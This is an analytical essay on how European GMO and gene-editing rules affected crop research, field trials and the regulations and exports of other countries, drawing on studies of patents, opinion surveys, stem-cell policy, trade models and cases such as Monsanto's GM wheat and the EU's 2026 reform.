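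The 2018 court ruling had no clear effect on these totals. With China excluded, countries other than the United States had 28% of the families in the 2019 study and at most 27% of first applications in the 2025 report. Crops are only part of both totals, so a loss in crops alone could be hard to see. For plants, Modder and Palazzoli found that yearly applications outside China peaked in 2019, soon after the ruling. However, that figure includes American applications, and they do not separate a European decline from an American one.

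Comparing medical and agricultural patents helps show how much of Europe's weakness crop rules could explain. The votes and national bans that restrict the growing of GM crops don't apply to drugs made with CRISPR. If crop rules were the main reason for Europe's weakness, Europe should do much better in medical patents than in agricultural ones. Martin-Laffon and colleagues found that it trailed far behind the United States and China in every sector, including medicine. Something broader must therefore explain a large part of the gap, such as the supply of investment or the habit of patenting early. Crop rules alone could explain only the amount by which Europe is weaker in crops than in medicine.

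Ricroch, Martin-Laffon and Kuntz draw a different conclusion from their data, writing that it would be "a delusion" to doubt that Europe's GMO bans had harmed its biotechnology, including in health. The bans could have this effect if, for example, investors avoided anything to do with genetic modification. Plant scientists also told DW in 2012 that BASF's decision could put young people off their field. But in Spain and Finland, notifications for medical research grew while those for plant research declined, which is hard to explain if hostility to modified crops was also driving medical scientists away.

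## What happened when rules or public opinion changed

If regulation held European research back, research should respond when the rules change, and much less when only public opinion changes. Opinion in Europe has changed considerably since the 1990s, and EU countries have treated field trials very differently under the same directive. England and Argentina have relaxed their rules for gene-edited plants, and the EU will do so in 2028.

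### Public opinion and sabotage

Ichim collected the results on GMOs from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys. A blank means the survey did not run that year.

| Year | Support GM food | Worry about GM ingredients in food | Worry about GMOs in farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 50% | | |
| 1999 | 39% | | |
| 2002 | 42% | | 30% |
| 2004 | | | 24% |
| 2005 | 32% | 63% | |
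| 2007 | | | 20% |
| 2010 | 26% | 66% | |
| 2011 | | | 19% |
| 2019 | | 27% | |

Support for GM food almost halved between 1996 and 2010, although the first and last surveys covered different populations because the EU grew from 15 to 27 countries. The early part of the decline is consistent with the first collapse in field trials. But trials then recovered as marketing approvals resumed, even though support fell from 42% to 32% between 2002 and 2005. Companies therefore seem to have paid more attention to the approvals than to the polls. Opinion may still have affected research slowly, by influencing governments. The second collapse in trials began in 2010, when support was at its lowest.

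Ichim relies most on the fall in worry about GM ingredients, from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, and argues that the law should follow the public's growing acceptance. If the fall were real, it would also be good evidence that public opinion did not cause the second collapse, because trials stayed at about ten a year while worry fell.

The 2019 figure is probably not comparable with the earlier ones. The 2019 survey appears to have asked people to pick their main concerns, whereas the earlier ones asked how worried they were about each risk, and that change alone would lower every percentage. GM ingredients ranked seventh of 14 food risks in 2005, sixth of 17 in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019. If people had stopped worrying about GM ingredients in particular, they should have dropped towards the bottom of the list.

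The fall in worry about GMOs in farming, from 30% to 19% over nine years, is more believable. But support for GM food also fell in that period, so people may have lost interest in GM crops, which few of them ever saw growing.

Opinion also depends on where the added genes come from. In 2010, 33% of respondents supported a GM apple, but 55% supported an apple modified only with genes from apples or closely related species. EU law treated both as GMOs.

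Some opponents went further and destroyed trials. In 2012, Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist, documented attacks on public and government experiments across Europe, and Ichim lists growing vandalism among the reasons for the decline in trials. An attack can destroy a whole season's data at a public institute. Some researchers never applied to run a trial because they feared an attack, and this may have reduced the number of trials more than the attacks themselves did.

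Protection is possible at a price. Swiss researchers test modified wheat, barley and maize at dedicated, fenced sites, according to Ricroch and colleagues.

### One directive, different countries

Ricroch and colleagues describe how EU countries differed in 2022–2023, although they all applied the same directive.

| Country | Trials in 2022–2023 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| France | None since 2013 | No legal ban, but no applications either |
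| Germany | None since 2017 | A political choice by the government |
| Italy | None | Funding for crop biotechnology had dried up |
| Spain | None | Trials allowed, some requests pending in 2023 |
| Belgium | Yes | Gene-edited maize |
| Denmark | Yes | Gene-edited potatoes |
| Sweden | Yes | Gene-edited potatoes and poplars |

France, which lost some trials to the United Kingdom and Argentina, is the clearest case of research leaving without a ban. Until 2022, England's trial procedure was essentially the same as France's, because Britain had kept the EU's rules after Brexit. The directive therefore cannot have been the reason trials moved from France to England before then.

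Ricroch and colleagues say the end of trials in Germany had "nothing to do with regulations". They also say large firms such as Bayer and BASF had already moved their research centers out of the EU, but BASF's own staff figures contradict this. In Italy, the public debate made supporting crop biotechnology politically damaging, and public and private funding gradually fell to zero. In June 2023, Italian parties voted unanimously to allow field trials of plants made with newer techniques.

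More surprisingly, Spain had no trials in 2022–2023, although it had kept its trials after 1998 and its farmers were still growing about 115,000 hectares of modified maize in 2018. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had trials but no commercial modified crops. A likely reason is that companies run trials for new products rather than crops already being grown, and by then they had little hope of getting another crop approved for European farmers. Public institutes, which depend less on a market, could continue.

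Permission to grow a crop doesn't guarantee that farmers will grow it. Ichim counts eleven countries that chose to keep growing GM crops legal under the 2015 law, but by 2018 only Spain and Portugal grew any. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had stopped voluntarily. Ichim attributes this to crop prices, low pest pressure and discouraging paperwork.

These differences show that national politics and funding can end trials without any change in EU law. But comparing member states can't isolate how much the EU's approval system contributed, because winning approval for a new crop was nearly impossible in all of them.

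### England's shorter route to a trial

England's case is unusually informative because it changed its trial rules before its marketing rules. Since 2022, researchers there have been able to start a trial of a "qualifying" modified plant 20 days after notifying the government, without a risk assessment or formal consent. A plant qualifies if its genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional methods, including older forms of mutagenesis. Transgenic plants still need the full permit.

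The first releases began about a month later, according to Zimny. Nobody can design and grow a new gene-edited crop in a month, so researchers must have had plants ready. The old procedure had evidently been delaying some trials, even though English farmers could not yet buy the resulting seed. This fits the earlier sign that permits burden public institutes more than large companies.

A rough before-and-after comparison supports the same conclusion. The UK granted only nine consents for GMO trials of any kind in 2002–2009, but Ohne Gentechnik's later breakdown lists 18 trials of gene-edited plants alone in the UK and 35 in the whole EU. The UK therefore had more than three times as many of these trials per person as the EU. However, the UK total may include a few trials from before the reform, and the country's strong public plant-science institutes might have put it ahead even without the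 reform.

The EU is also a poor comparison group for England, because its own trials of gene-edited plants were increasing as it moved toward lighter rules. A fair test needs separate yearly figures for the EU and the United Kingdom, starting well before 2022, but Testbiotech's total for Europe combines the two. Transgenic trials in England would make a useful second comparison, since their rules did not change. Testbiotech complains that the public has hardly any access to information about British releases, which makes future counts less reliable.

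Parliament passed the second part of the reform, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, in March 2023 to open the market to these plants. *Review 606*, from the campaign site GMWatch, reports that in June 2026 the High Court found the government's decision to drop mandatory labeling and traceability irrational and unlawful. A company choosing where to develop a crop therefore has more settled rules for trials in England than for sales there.

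### Argentina's 2015 rule

Argentina relaxed its rules seven years before England. Since 2015, developers there have been able to ask regulators whether a gene-edited plant counts as a GMO. If the plant contains no new combination of genetic material, it is not a GMO and the developer doesn't have to go through the GMO approval process.

In 2020, the Argentine researchers Whelan, Gutti and Lema published a study of the first four years of these requests. Small and medium-sized firms and public institutes made most of them, whereas large multinationals had dominated the country's GMO approvals. This would be expected if costly approval favors large companies. But CRISPR is also cheaper and easier to use than older methods, so small developers might have entered the field under the old rules too. A request also costs little, and many of the plants may never reach farmers. The comparison shows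 a change in who develops crops, but it does not show whether any developers moved to Argentina from Europe.

### A stronger test from stem-cell research

Economists have used a much better method to study a restriction on another field of biology. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into any tissue. Federal money could support work only on cell lines that already existed. The research stayed legal, and states, charities and companies could still pay for it.

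Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, asked how American research would have developed without the limit. They started with a set of core papers from before August 2001 and counted the later papers that cited them, by country. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that biologists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not touch. In outline, the estimate is

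effect = (change in US stem-cell papers relative to other countries) − (the same change for RNA interference)

The second bracket removes the effects of anything that influenced American biology generally, such as the spread of research to Asia or the disruption after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Output at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because researchers there found other funders. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners also declined less than purely American ones.

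In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) instead found no significant overall effect by 2010. They compared countries' shares of the papers in each field and credited each paper to every country with an author on it.

| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
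| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with constrained rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 embryonic stem-cell papers appeared in the first five years after the field's founding study of November 1998, so a share calculated over the whole period to 2010 is based almost entirely on papers published after the slump that Furman and colleagues found. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag. An equal share also does not prove that the policy did no harm in the long run. An American team published the founding study, so without the limit the United States might have led this field by more than it led the others.

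Both studies suggest that scientists adapted more than they emigrated. American states spent $250 million on the field in 2007, and research became concentrated in the states that funded it, especially California. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author. In this field, Americans worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with restrictive rules, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

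Foreign research also grew without anyone moving. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. This growth would have shown up in a count of foreign papers, and a careless reader could have mistaken it for relocation.

The gap was larger and lasted longer in countries with outright restrictions. These countries, which included Germany, France and Japan, typically banned embryonic stem-cell research but allowed work on other stem cells. Their share of embryonic stem-cell papers was less than half their share of papers in either comparison field. Part of the gap may reflect the public attitudes that produced the laws, since a reluctant public also tends to fund less of the work.

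### Why GMO research has no equivalent study

Furman and colleagues say their method requires a surprise policy change on a known date and a similar field that the policy does not affect. European GMO policy meets neither condition well. The moratorium developed informally over months and coincided with a fall in public support. Companies could anticipate it and cut projects early.

A good comparison field is also hard to find. Conventional plant breeding is a flawed choice because some small companies went back to it when they gave up on GMOs. If researchers move from GMOs to conventional breeding, comparing the two fields counts each of them twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, and exaggerates the effect. Medical biotechnology avoids this problem but has different customers and funders.

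The output of seed companies is also harder to observe, because they publish little compared with academic stem-cell scientists. The best public record of crop development is the trial register, which exists only because of the rules under study.

The 2018 court ruling on gene editing is the closest to a usable case because it has an exact date and regulators in Sweden and Germany had expected a more lenient outcome for some plants. One could count the European papers that cited the main pre-ruling papers on CRISPR in plants after July 2018, and compare these with papers on CRISPR in medicine. This comparison would still mostly measure laboratory science, which the ruling affected least.

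Stem-cell research may also be a misleading guide to how well crop research could recover. American stem-cell scientists replaced one funder with others, including California. A seed company that loses the European market can't replace those sales with research grants, though it can develop crops for other markets, such as Brazil.

### The EU's 2026 reform as a future test

On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a law that will exempt many gene-edited plants from its GMO rules. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories.

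Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. For plants with targeted changes to their own DNA, each change may replace or insert at most 20 DNA "letters", or delete any number. Separate criteria cover plants that receive DNA from species they could cross with. A plant may have at most 20 changes in total per basic set of chromosomes. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide can't qualify. Plants covered by the new law that don't qualify for category 1 go into category 2. They stay under an adapted form of the GMO rules, and governments can still ban their cultivation. The new law doesn't cover transgenic plants, edited animals or edited micro-organisms.

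Before the first field trial of a category 1 plant, the developer must ask a national authority to confirm its status. The authority has 30 working days to report, other governments and the Commission have 20 days to object, and the authority then has another 10 working days to decide. That adds up to about 11 weeks, slightly less than the current 90 days for a trial permit and far longer than England's 20 days. If anyone objects, the Commission needs about four months from the original request just to prepare a decision.

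The greater saving comes later, because one decision covers both trials and sales, requires no risk assessment, and extends to offspring produced by ordinary crossing. This resolves Zimny's main complaint about the current trial permits. Seed must carry an "NGT-1" label, but food need not.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Researchers will face several problems in measuring its effect.

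- **The trial register will stop working as a measure.** Category 1 plants will leave the GMO rules, so their trials should disappear from the register. The count could fall after 2028 even if researchers plant far more. A new public database will list each approved plant, its traits and the developer's name and address, but one entry could stand for a single plot or for hundreds.
- **Developers know what is coming.** The Commission proposed the law in 2023, and trials of gene-edited plants had been rising before its adoption. A comparison that starts in 2028 would miss any early response, so the baseline should come from before 2023.
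- **The obvious comparison group is nearly empty.** Herbicide-tolerant edited plants will stay under the stricter rules, but Ricroch and colleagues found that every recent EU trial of an edited plant already fitted the lighter category as the Commission had proposed it. Breeders may also abandon excluded traits in favor of permitted ones, which would make the reform look more powerful than it was.
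- **Several obstacles will disappear together.** Developers of category 1 plants will no longer have to follow the GMO rules on publishing trial sites. If trials return to France, lighter paperwork, a better market and less fear of vandalism could all have contributed.

The most useful data would track individual breeding projects, recording where the staff work, where the trials take place and which farmers the crop is for. That would show whether research had moved back to Europe or only its target market had changed. The law applies equally to imports, so an American company could bring an existing crop to Europe without opening a laboratory there. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* mentions low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize among the edited plants already on sale or in advanced development elsewhere. More edited varieties on European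 farms would therefore be weak evidence that research had come back.

The Commission plans a monitoring program that covers small firms, the breeding sector and Europe's competitive position, with a draft due in the third quarter of 2027. The program will not be legally binding and will depend on governments supplying data. The first official report is due three to seven years after the first decision under the new rules, and a full evaluation two to three years after that. If the first decision comes in 2028, the evaluation would be due between 2033 and 2038.

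The early reactions Agriland reports include praise but no investment plans. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision" and urged the Commission to implement it on time. Companies have reasons to wait before investing, since the Commission does not expect to adopt the detailed rules on what developers must prove until early 2028. GMWatch also reports that opponents are launching lawsuits against the reform.

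## Whether Europe changed the rules and products of other countries

The Brussels effect can work through foreign governments or foreign companies. Either route would also matter for research, since a developer who leaves Europe gains little by moving to a country that has turned against GM crops because of Europe.

### The Cartagena Protocol

The main treaty on GMOs is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. Governments adopted it in 2000 as a supplement to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, and it took effect in 2003. The exporting side must get the importing government's consent before the first shipment of GM seed or any other living GMO meant for release outdoors. The importing government bases its decision on a risk assessment but may refuse while the science is uncertain. The rules are lighter for GM grain meant for food, feed or processing. Governments post their approvals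 of such grain in a shared database, and importing countries decide under their own laws whether to accept it.

Like European law, the protocol requires consent case by case and allows precaution. It also lets governments consider social and economic effects. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, object that nobody has the methods or data to assess many of these effects. They call the protocol one of the biggest barriers to innovation in the field.

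By 2024 the protocol had 173 parties. The United States, Argentina and Canada, which are the first, third and fourth largest growers of GM crops, were not among them. Ludlow and colleagues compared membership with the planting of GM crops in 55 countries up to 2019. Of the 49 parties in the sample, 19 (39%) grew GM crops, compared with five of the six countries outside the treaty.

Ludlow and colleagues accept that this does not prove the treaty kept crops out, and the dates give another reason to doubt it. The three big growers outside the treaty began planting GM crops between 1995 and 1997, before it existed. It is more likely that they stayed out because they had crops to export than the reverse. Brazil and India, the other two of the five largest growers, joined and still planted on a huge scale. Member governments can therefore still approve crops, though they must follow a procedure.

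### Robert Paarlberg's argument about Africa

For the first decade of GM farming, South Africa was the only African country to grow the crops commercially. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg made the best-known case that Europe was responsible. He argued that European caution reached African governments through aid programs, campaign groups, the threat of lost exports, and UN projects that helped them draft biosafety laws.

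Other writers describe some of the same channels. Ludlow and colleagues say that some members of the treaty exported their own style of regulation by paying for aid programs and national biosafety frameworks. *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) reports that European governments were very reluctant to include crop biotechnology in their development aid, and that many poor countries refused such help because they feared it would hurt their exports. Neither source measures how much these practices changed any particular law.

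Paarlberg himself documented a weakness in the export argument. *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries* (Gruère and Sengupta, 2009) cites his 2006 finding that countries in eastern and southern Africa sold very little to the European markets that avoid GM products. Fear of losing exports could still have driven policy, but only if officials overestimated the danger or listened mainly to the few exporters who faced it.

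Graff and colleagues argue that organized interests explain why poor countries would model their rules on those of wealthy Europe, just as they explain Europe's own rules. The small farmers and poor consumers who would benefit from the crops rarely organize, but when farmers do, policy can change quickly. Indian regulators seemed determined to block insect-resistant cotton until cotton farmers' reaction overwhelmed them. On this view, European law gives local groups a model for a policy they already want.

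The two explanations are compatible, since a trade association of vegetable exporters both lobbies at home and passes on European preferences. But they predict different laws. If European advice and money had been decisive, African laws should be similar, whereas if domestic politics had been decisive, they should vary from country to country.

### Sixty countries' rules and their trade

Vigani, Raimondi and Olper (2012), in *International trade and endogenous standards*, scored how strict the GMO rules of 60 countries were in about 2007. They gave points in six areas: approval, risk assessment, labeling, traceability, "coexistence" (rules that keep GM and other crops apart on farms) and membership of international agreements. They then converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

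The American score of 0.35 corresponds to 7 points out of 20 on the published scale: two for an approval process that compares new crops with existing ones, two for mandatory risk assessment, one for voluntary labeling, one for limited tracing, one for membership in one agreement, and none for coexistence. A country with the full set of European rules gets 15 points, or 0.75. The EU average was 0.69, because countries such as Spain (0.60) had looser coexistence rules.

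If most governments had copied Europe, scores should have clustered around 0.69. The average was 0.50, and developing countries tended to rank low unless they had declared themselves GM-free. Of the four African countries in the sample, Zambia and Zimbabwe were GM-free and scored higher than any EU member, Kenya was among the lowest, and South Africa scored no higher than the United States. These four don't seem to have followed a single model, though four countries are too few to settle the argument about Africa.

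Inaction can also look like permissiveness in the index. A country with no approval procedure scores zero for approval, even though developers there may have no legal way to sell a GM crop.

Labeling spread further than the rest of the European system. Wisner (2003), in *Market Risks of Genetically Modified Wheat*, counted at least 37 countries with mandatory GM food labels in mid-2003, when the EU had 15 members. But these countries did not all adopt the EU's threshold, which required a label at 1% GM material. China's threshold was zero and Japan's was 5%.

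Vigani and colleagues also tested whether countries with similar rules traded more. They used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from their size, the distance between them and costs such as tariffs. The data covered maize, soybeans, rapeseed and some cotton products in 2005–2007. Exports between two countries were about 33% higher when the gap between their scores was one standard deviation (0.188) smaller. France's gap with Chile and its gap with Switzerland differ by roughly 0.188. Differences in labeling mattered most, followed by approval and traceability.

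Causation could also run the other way, because governments may write rules to suit the trade they already have. Vigani and colleagues therefore predicted each country's rules from those of its five nearest neighbors, which its own trade is less likely to have influenced. The effect rose to 53%, even though this figure assumes a smaller step of 0.161. At the original step, it would be about 64%. The estimate could still be biased, because neighbors also share climates and customers, which could affect trade directly.

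These results give exporters a reason to copy their customers' rules, but they don't show that any did. In a 2010 draft, *GMO Regulations, International Trade and the Imperialism of Standards*, the same three economists went further, calling the pattern consistent with large importers "dictating" the rules to developing countries. The published version has a plainer title, omits this claim from its abstract and conclusions, and finds no significant effect on developing countries' exports. That finding is weak evidence about those countries, because they supplied only about 1% of the exports by value.

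In a companion study, *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information* (2012), Vigani and Olper found that a country's trade position helped to explain how strict its rules were, as did two domestic factors, its potential gains from growing GM crops and its consumers' aversion to risk.

### Supermarkets and foreign governments

European food companies often went further than the law required. Gruère and Sengupta cite a 2005 Greenpeace report that 27 of Europe's 30 largest retailers had a policy of avoiding GM ingredients. In a survey of 45 retailers for his thesis, *The Political Economy of Food Standards*, Vigani found that many European supermarkets set stricter GM standards than public regulation did, while American retailers followed the regulations. The law still contributed, because companies had to disclose GM ingredients on the label, where hostile shoppers and campaigners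 could see them.

Gruère and Sengupta looked for cases where such private standards had affected government decisions in exporting countries. They searched published reports, wrote to experts, and interviewed people in South Africa, Namibia and Kenya. They found 29 cases in 21 countries. In their abstract they call these developing countries, but eight of the cases come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

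| Country | Feared loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Potato exports to Greece and other EU countries | Rejected a GM potato for commercial release |
| Namibia | Beef exports to the EU | Banned GM maize from South Africa, used as cattle feed |
| Zambia | Exports of green beans, organic baby corn and honey | Banned GM food aid and imports |
| Uganda | Organic cotton sales in Europe | No field trial of insect-resistant cotton |
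| India | Basmati rice exports to Europe | Rejected new field trials of GM rice, partly for this reason |
| Thailand | Exports of papaya and other produce to Europe | Banned all GM field trials |

The last three rows concern research as well as products. Partly because of European customers, a developer who left Europe would have found these countries harder to work in. In those cases European demand reduced research abroad instead of moving it there, an effect that counts of European field trials would not show.

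The supermarkets rarely approached foreign governments. Local exporters did so for them, often alongside organic farming groups and campaigners against GMOs. Gruère and Sengupta judge many of the resulting fears irrational, especially in Africa. The potato that Egypt rejected, for example, was not a variety it exported. Kenyan tea exporters had to provide GM-free certificates although no GM tea existed. Officials and traders tended to assume that nobody could keep GM and other crops apart, and that Europe and Japan were the only possible customers.

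"Irrational" may be too strong a word for a small exporter, because some buyers threatened to avoid whole countries or regions that grew a GM crop. Growing it separately might not have kept those buyers. Gruère and Sengupta collected only cases where private standards seemed to matter. They left out cases where governments faced the same pressure and approved the crop anyway, so their evidence does not show how often the pressure worked.

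Buyers outside Europe also mattered. Australian states refused GM canola partly because they feared losing sales to Japan, and an American food company warned about GM cocoa in Indonesia.

### Monsanto's wheat

In 1997 Monsanto began developing a GM spring wheat that tolerated Roundup, the company's weedkiller. The wheat was a high-quality type that millers use for bread. Monsanto applied for approval in the United States and Canada, but shelved the project on 10 May 2004.

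Wisner, an agricultural economist at Iowa State University, had warned the previous year that the wheat could cost American growers 30 to 50% of their foreign market for this type. He expected prices to drop by about a third, to the level of wheat for animal feed. His study gives the shares of American exports in 2001–02:

| Destination | Hard red spring wheat (the type Monsanto modified) | Durum wheat (for pasta) |
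|---|---|---|
| EU | 16% | 66% |
| Japan | 24% | no separate figure |
| Philippines, Taiwan and South Korea | 29% | no separate figure |
| North Africa | no separate figure | 22% |
| Countries unlikely to label or ban GM wheat | 6% | 6% |

Japan and its neighbors mattered much more than Europe as markets for the wheat that Monsanto had modified. In an August 2002 survey by an American wheat export group, every Chinese, South Korean and Japanese buyer said they would not buy the GM wheat. Europe's leverage came mainly through durum, which Monsanto had not modified but which grew on the same farms and passed through the same grain elevators. The head of Italy's largest milling company said the company would probably have to avoid all wheat from regions that grew GM wheat. Britain's largest miller gave a similar warning.

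Stated intentions like these are weaker evidence than lost sales. The Western Organization of Resource Councils, which campaigned against the wheat, circulated Wisner's study, and his forecast assumed that foreign buyers would do what they said. The Canadian Wheat Board (2004), which marketed western Canada's wheat, announced that buyers of 87% of it required a guarantee that it was not GM. Buyers gave up almost nothing by demanding this guarantee, because no GM wheat was on the market. Still, the demand was widespread. All ten of the board's largest markets for this wheat required the guarantee, and only two of them, the United Kingdom and Italy, were in the EU.

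Monsanto gave other reasons for dropping the wheat. According to CBS News' *Monsanto Co. Drops Biotech Wheat*, it cited a 25% fall in the area of North American spring wheat since 1997 and a lack of "widespread industry alignment". The University of Colorado's *Mixed Messages on GMOs* quotes a statement by executive vice president Carl Casale that the wheat added value for only some growers and was less attractive than the company's other projects. Wheat accounted for less than $5 million of an annual research budget of about $500 million, so dropping it cost the company little. But the industry was divided largely because many growers feared for their exports, so Monsanto's explanation still depended partly on foreign customers.

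Canadian regulation also played a part. Berwald, Carter and Gruère (2006), in *Rejecting New Technology*, point out that Canada had strict rules on releasing new wheat varieties, while the United States had almost none. Monsanto had promised the American industry that it would launch the wheat in both countries at once or in neither. Berwald and colleagues conclude that Canada's bias against new varieties therefore acted as a veto for the continent.

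Canada had not formally refused Roundup Ready wheat when Monsanto gave up on it. The Western Producer's *Market 'risk' once part of process* (2003) reports that the government had resisted adding a cost-benefit test to the approval process because it did not want to politicize a scientific decision. A report for the US Department of Agriculture, Mullins's *Canadian Controversy Over Roundup Ready Wheat* (2003), found that the government nevertheless seemed willing to support whatever western growers decided. The opponents' main argument was the fear of losing exports, and Monsanto's promise allowed Canadian opposition to stop an American launch. Europe contributed to that fear, but Japan probably contributed at least as much.

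Monsanto cancelled this research in North America and then redirected its work. It said it would concentrate on new traits in other crops, having already developed GM maize, soybeans and cotton.

To get around this problem, some farm groups in the United States, Canada and Australia agreed in 2009 to support launching GM wheat at the same time, according to GMWatch's *Canadian Wheat Board cautious about GM wheat*. If all the large exporters switched together, buyers would have fewer sources of non-GM wheat. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020, but it could not be sold until Brazil, the main foreign buyer of Argentine wheat, also approved it.

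### Waiting for European import approval

For soybeans and maize, European rules mainly influence when other countries introduce new genetically modified varieties. Shippers mix harvests, so a cargo from Argentina may contain a soybean variety that Argentina has approved but the EU has not, and European inspectors can turn the cargo away. Seed companies and exporters therefore have a reason to wait for EU approval.

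Sometimes the exporting country's government requires a company to wait for EU approval before selling a crop. In November 2026 Argentina approved a soybean from the local subsidiary of Beijing Dabeinong Biotechnology. The soybean tolerates two weedkillers and resists certain caterpillars. Argentine regulators found its risks comparable to those of other commercial soybeans and judged it fit for people and animals to eat. But Punto Biz's *Aprobaron una nueva variedad de soja transgénica en Argentina* (2026) reports that the company may sell it only once the EU has authorized it. El Litoral's *Autorizan una nueva soja transgénica resistente a insectos y herbicidas* (2026) adds that the company needs a plan for managing insects.

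The soybean combines three modifications that Argentina had already approved for sale, but in the EU the combination needs its own authorization. A Chinese company and Argentine farmers therefore have to wait for a European decision, although Argentina has neither joined the Cartagena Protocol nor adopted the EU's GMO law. This is much more direct evidence of European influence than two countries having similar statutes.

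The size of the effect is harder to establish. Smart's European average of nearly five years suggests how long a company might wait, but a company can shorten the wait by applying to the EU before it has approval at home. Other customers have this power too. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant soybean in 2015 on condition that China accept it, and China did so only in 2022.

### Why wheat stopped and soybeans did not

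In 2003 Bernauer thought that the split between American and European rules was having a "chilling effect" on GM maize and soybeans and delaying GM wheat and rice. He doubted that farmers would keep planting GM crops at the same rate. GM crops covered about 58 million hectares worldwide in 2002 and, according to Ichim, 191.7 million hectares in 26 countries in 2018, more than three times as much. Ludlow and colleagues count 29 producing countries in data that run to 2019. European reluctance may have slowed this growth, but it did not prevent it.

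The pattern of approvals helps to explain why. Ichim counts the approvals that governments granted between 1992 and 2018:

| Type of approval | World | EU | EU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,063 | 99 | 4.8% |
| Animal feed | 1,461 | 100 | 6.8% |
| Cultivation or other outdoor release | 825 | 3 | 0.4% |

Europe was closed to growing GM crops but fairly open to importing them. American and Brazilian farmers could grow GM soybeans and keep their European customers, provided the EU had approved those varieties for import. Wheat growers could not count on this, because millers and shoppers, as well as governments, resisted GM wheat. Wisner expected a GM label to drive away many customers even if the EU approved the wheat.

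Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect separate the crops fairly well. In the table, the "target" is the exporter's sales, because the question is whether exporters could avoid Europe's rules by selling elsewhere.

| Condition | GM wheat | GM soybeans and maize |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Held. The EU and Japan bought 40% of American exports of this wheat | Held for soybeans. Weaker for maize, because exports were only about 17% of demand for the American crop |
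| Ability to enforce | Held, mainly through millers' own buying policies | Held for import approvals |
| Strict rules | Held. Bread and pasta would have carried a GM label | Partly failed. Meat and milk from animals fed on GM crops needed no label |
| Target that cannot escape | Held. Few foreign buyers were indifferent | Failed for maize, which had a large home market. Soybean exporters had little need to escape |
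| Production that is hard to divide | Held. Under 5% of American elevators could handle GM and other grain separately | Held as well |

Europe alone could have met the first condition for durum, because it bought two-thirds of American durum exports, but not for spring wheat, where it bought less than Japan did.

All three crops were hard to separate by variety after harvest, but the effects differed. A single GM wheat variety threatened sales of all the other wheat in the grain elevator, so growers preferred to have none. In soybeans, mixing mattered only for varieties that the EU had not yet approved, so Europe had power over when new GM varieties were launched but not over whether farmers grew GM soybeans at all.

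American maize growers responded differently. They lost most of their European market but kept planting GM varieties because customers at home were more important. Demand from ethanol producers was also growing quickly. Wisner reports that attempts to market GM and non-GM grain separately had not saved the European sales.

Timing probably mattered as well. GM soybeans and maize reached world markets in 1996, before the moratorium, and were widespread by the time European buyers organized against them. Monsanto's wheat came later, when buyers already knew to ask for non-GM wheat. A GM wheat launched in 1996 might have fared better, although buyers might still have resisted it because people eat wheat directly.

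### The WTO ruling of 2006

The exporting countries also challenged European policy at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may restrict food imports on health grounds only if they have scientific support. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2006. As Ludlow and colleagues explain, the panel found that the moratorium of 1999 to 2003 had caused undue delay in approvals. It also found that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment.

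The panel ruled only on how the EU had applied its law, not on whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval in advance. The EU could comply by processing applications. The panel also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because none of the three complaining countries had joined it, so staying out of the treaty had preserved a legal advantage for them.

The EU had already resumed approvals before the WTO ruled in 2006. The ruling may have helped approvals continue, but the timing makes that hard to test. It had almost no visible effect on farming in Europe. The EU approved only one new GM crop for cultivation afterwards, BASF's Amflora potato, and in 2015 it gave its members a way to ban cultivation without giving a scientific reason. Bernauer had predicted that the WTO would find disputes of this kind very difficult to resolve.

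European rules had similarly little effect on the winning side's rules. Bernauer saw hardly any pressure on the United States, Canada or Argentina to tighten their approval and labeling standards. The two blocs could influence what each other sold, but neither adopted the other's law.

### Gene editing and the direction of influence

Many other governments exempted gene-edited plants with small changes, or without foreign DNA, from some or all of their GMO rules while the EU still regulated such plants as GMOs. The years below refer to the first relevant rule or official guidance.

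| Year | Country |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Argentina |
| 2017 | Chile |
| 2018 | Brazil, Colombia, United States |
| 2019 | Australia, Japan |
| 2020 | Nigeria |
| 2022 | India, Kenya, Philippines, England (field trials) |
| 2026 | EU (applies from 2028) |

These exemptions differ. Argentina, for example, decides plant by plant, while Australia exempts one kind of edit, in which the cell repairs a cut without supplied DNA to guide it.

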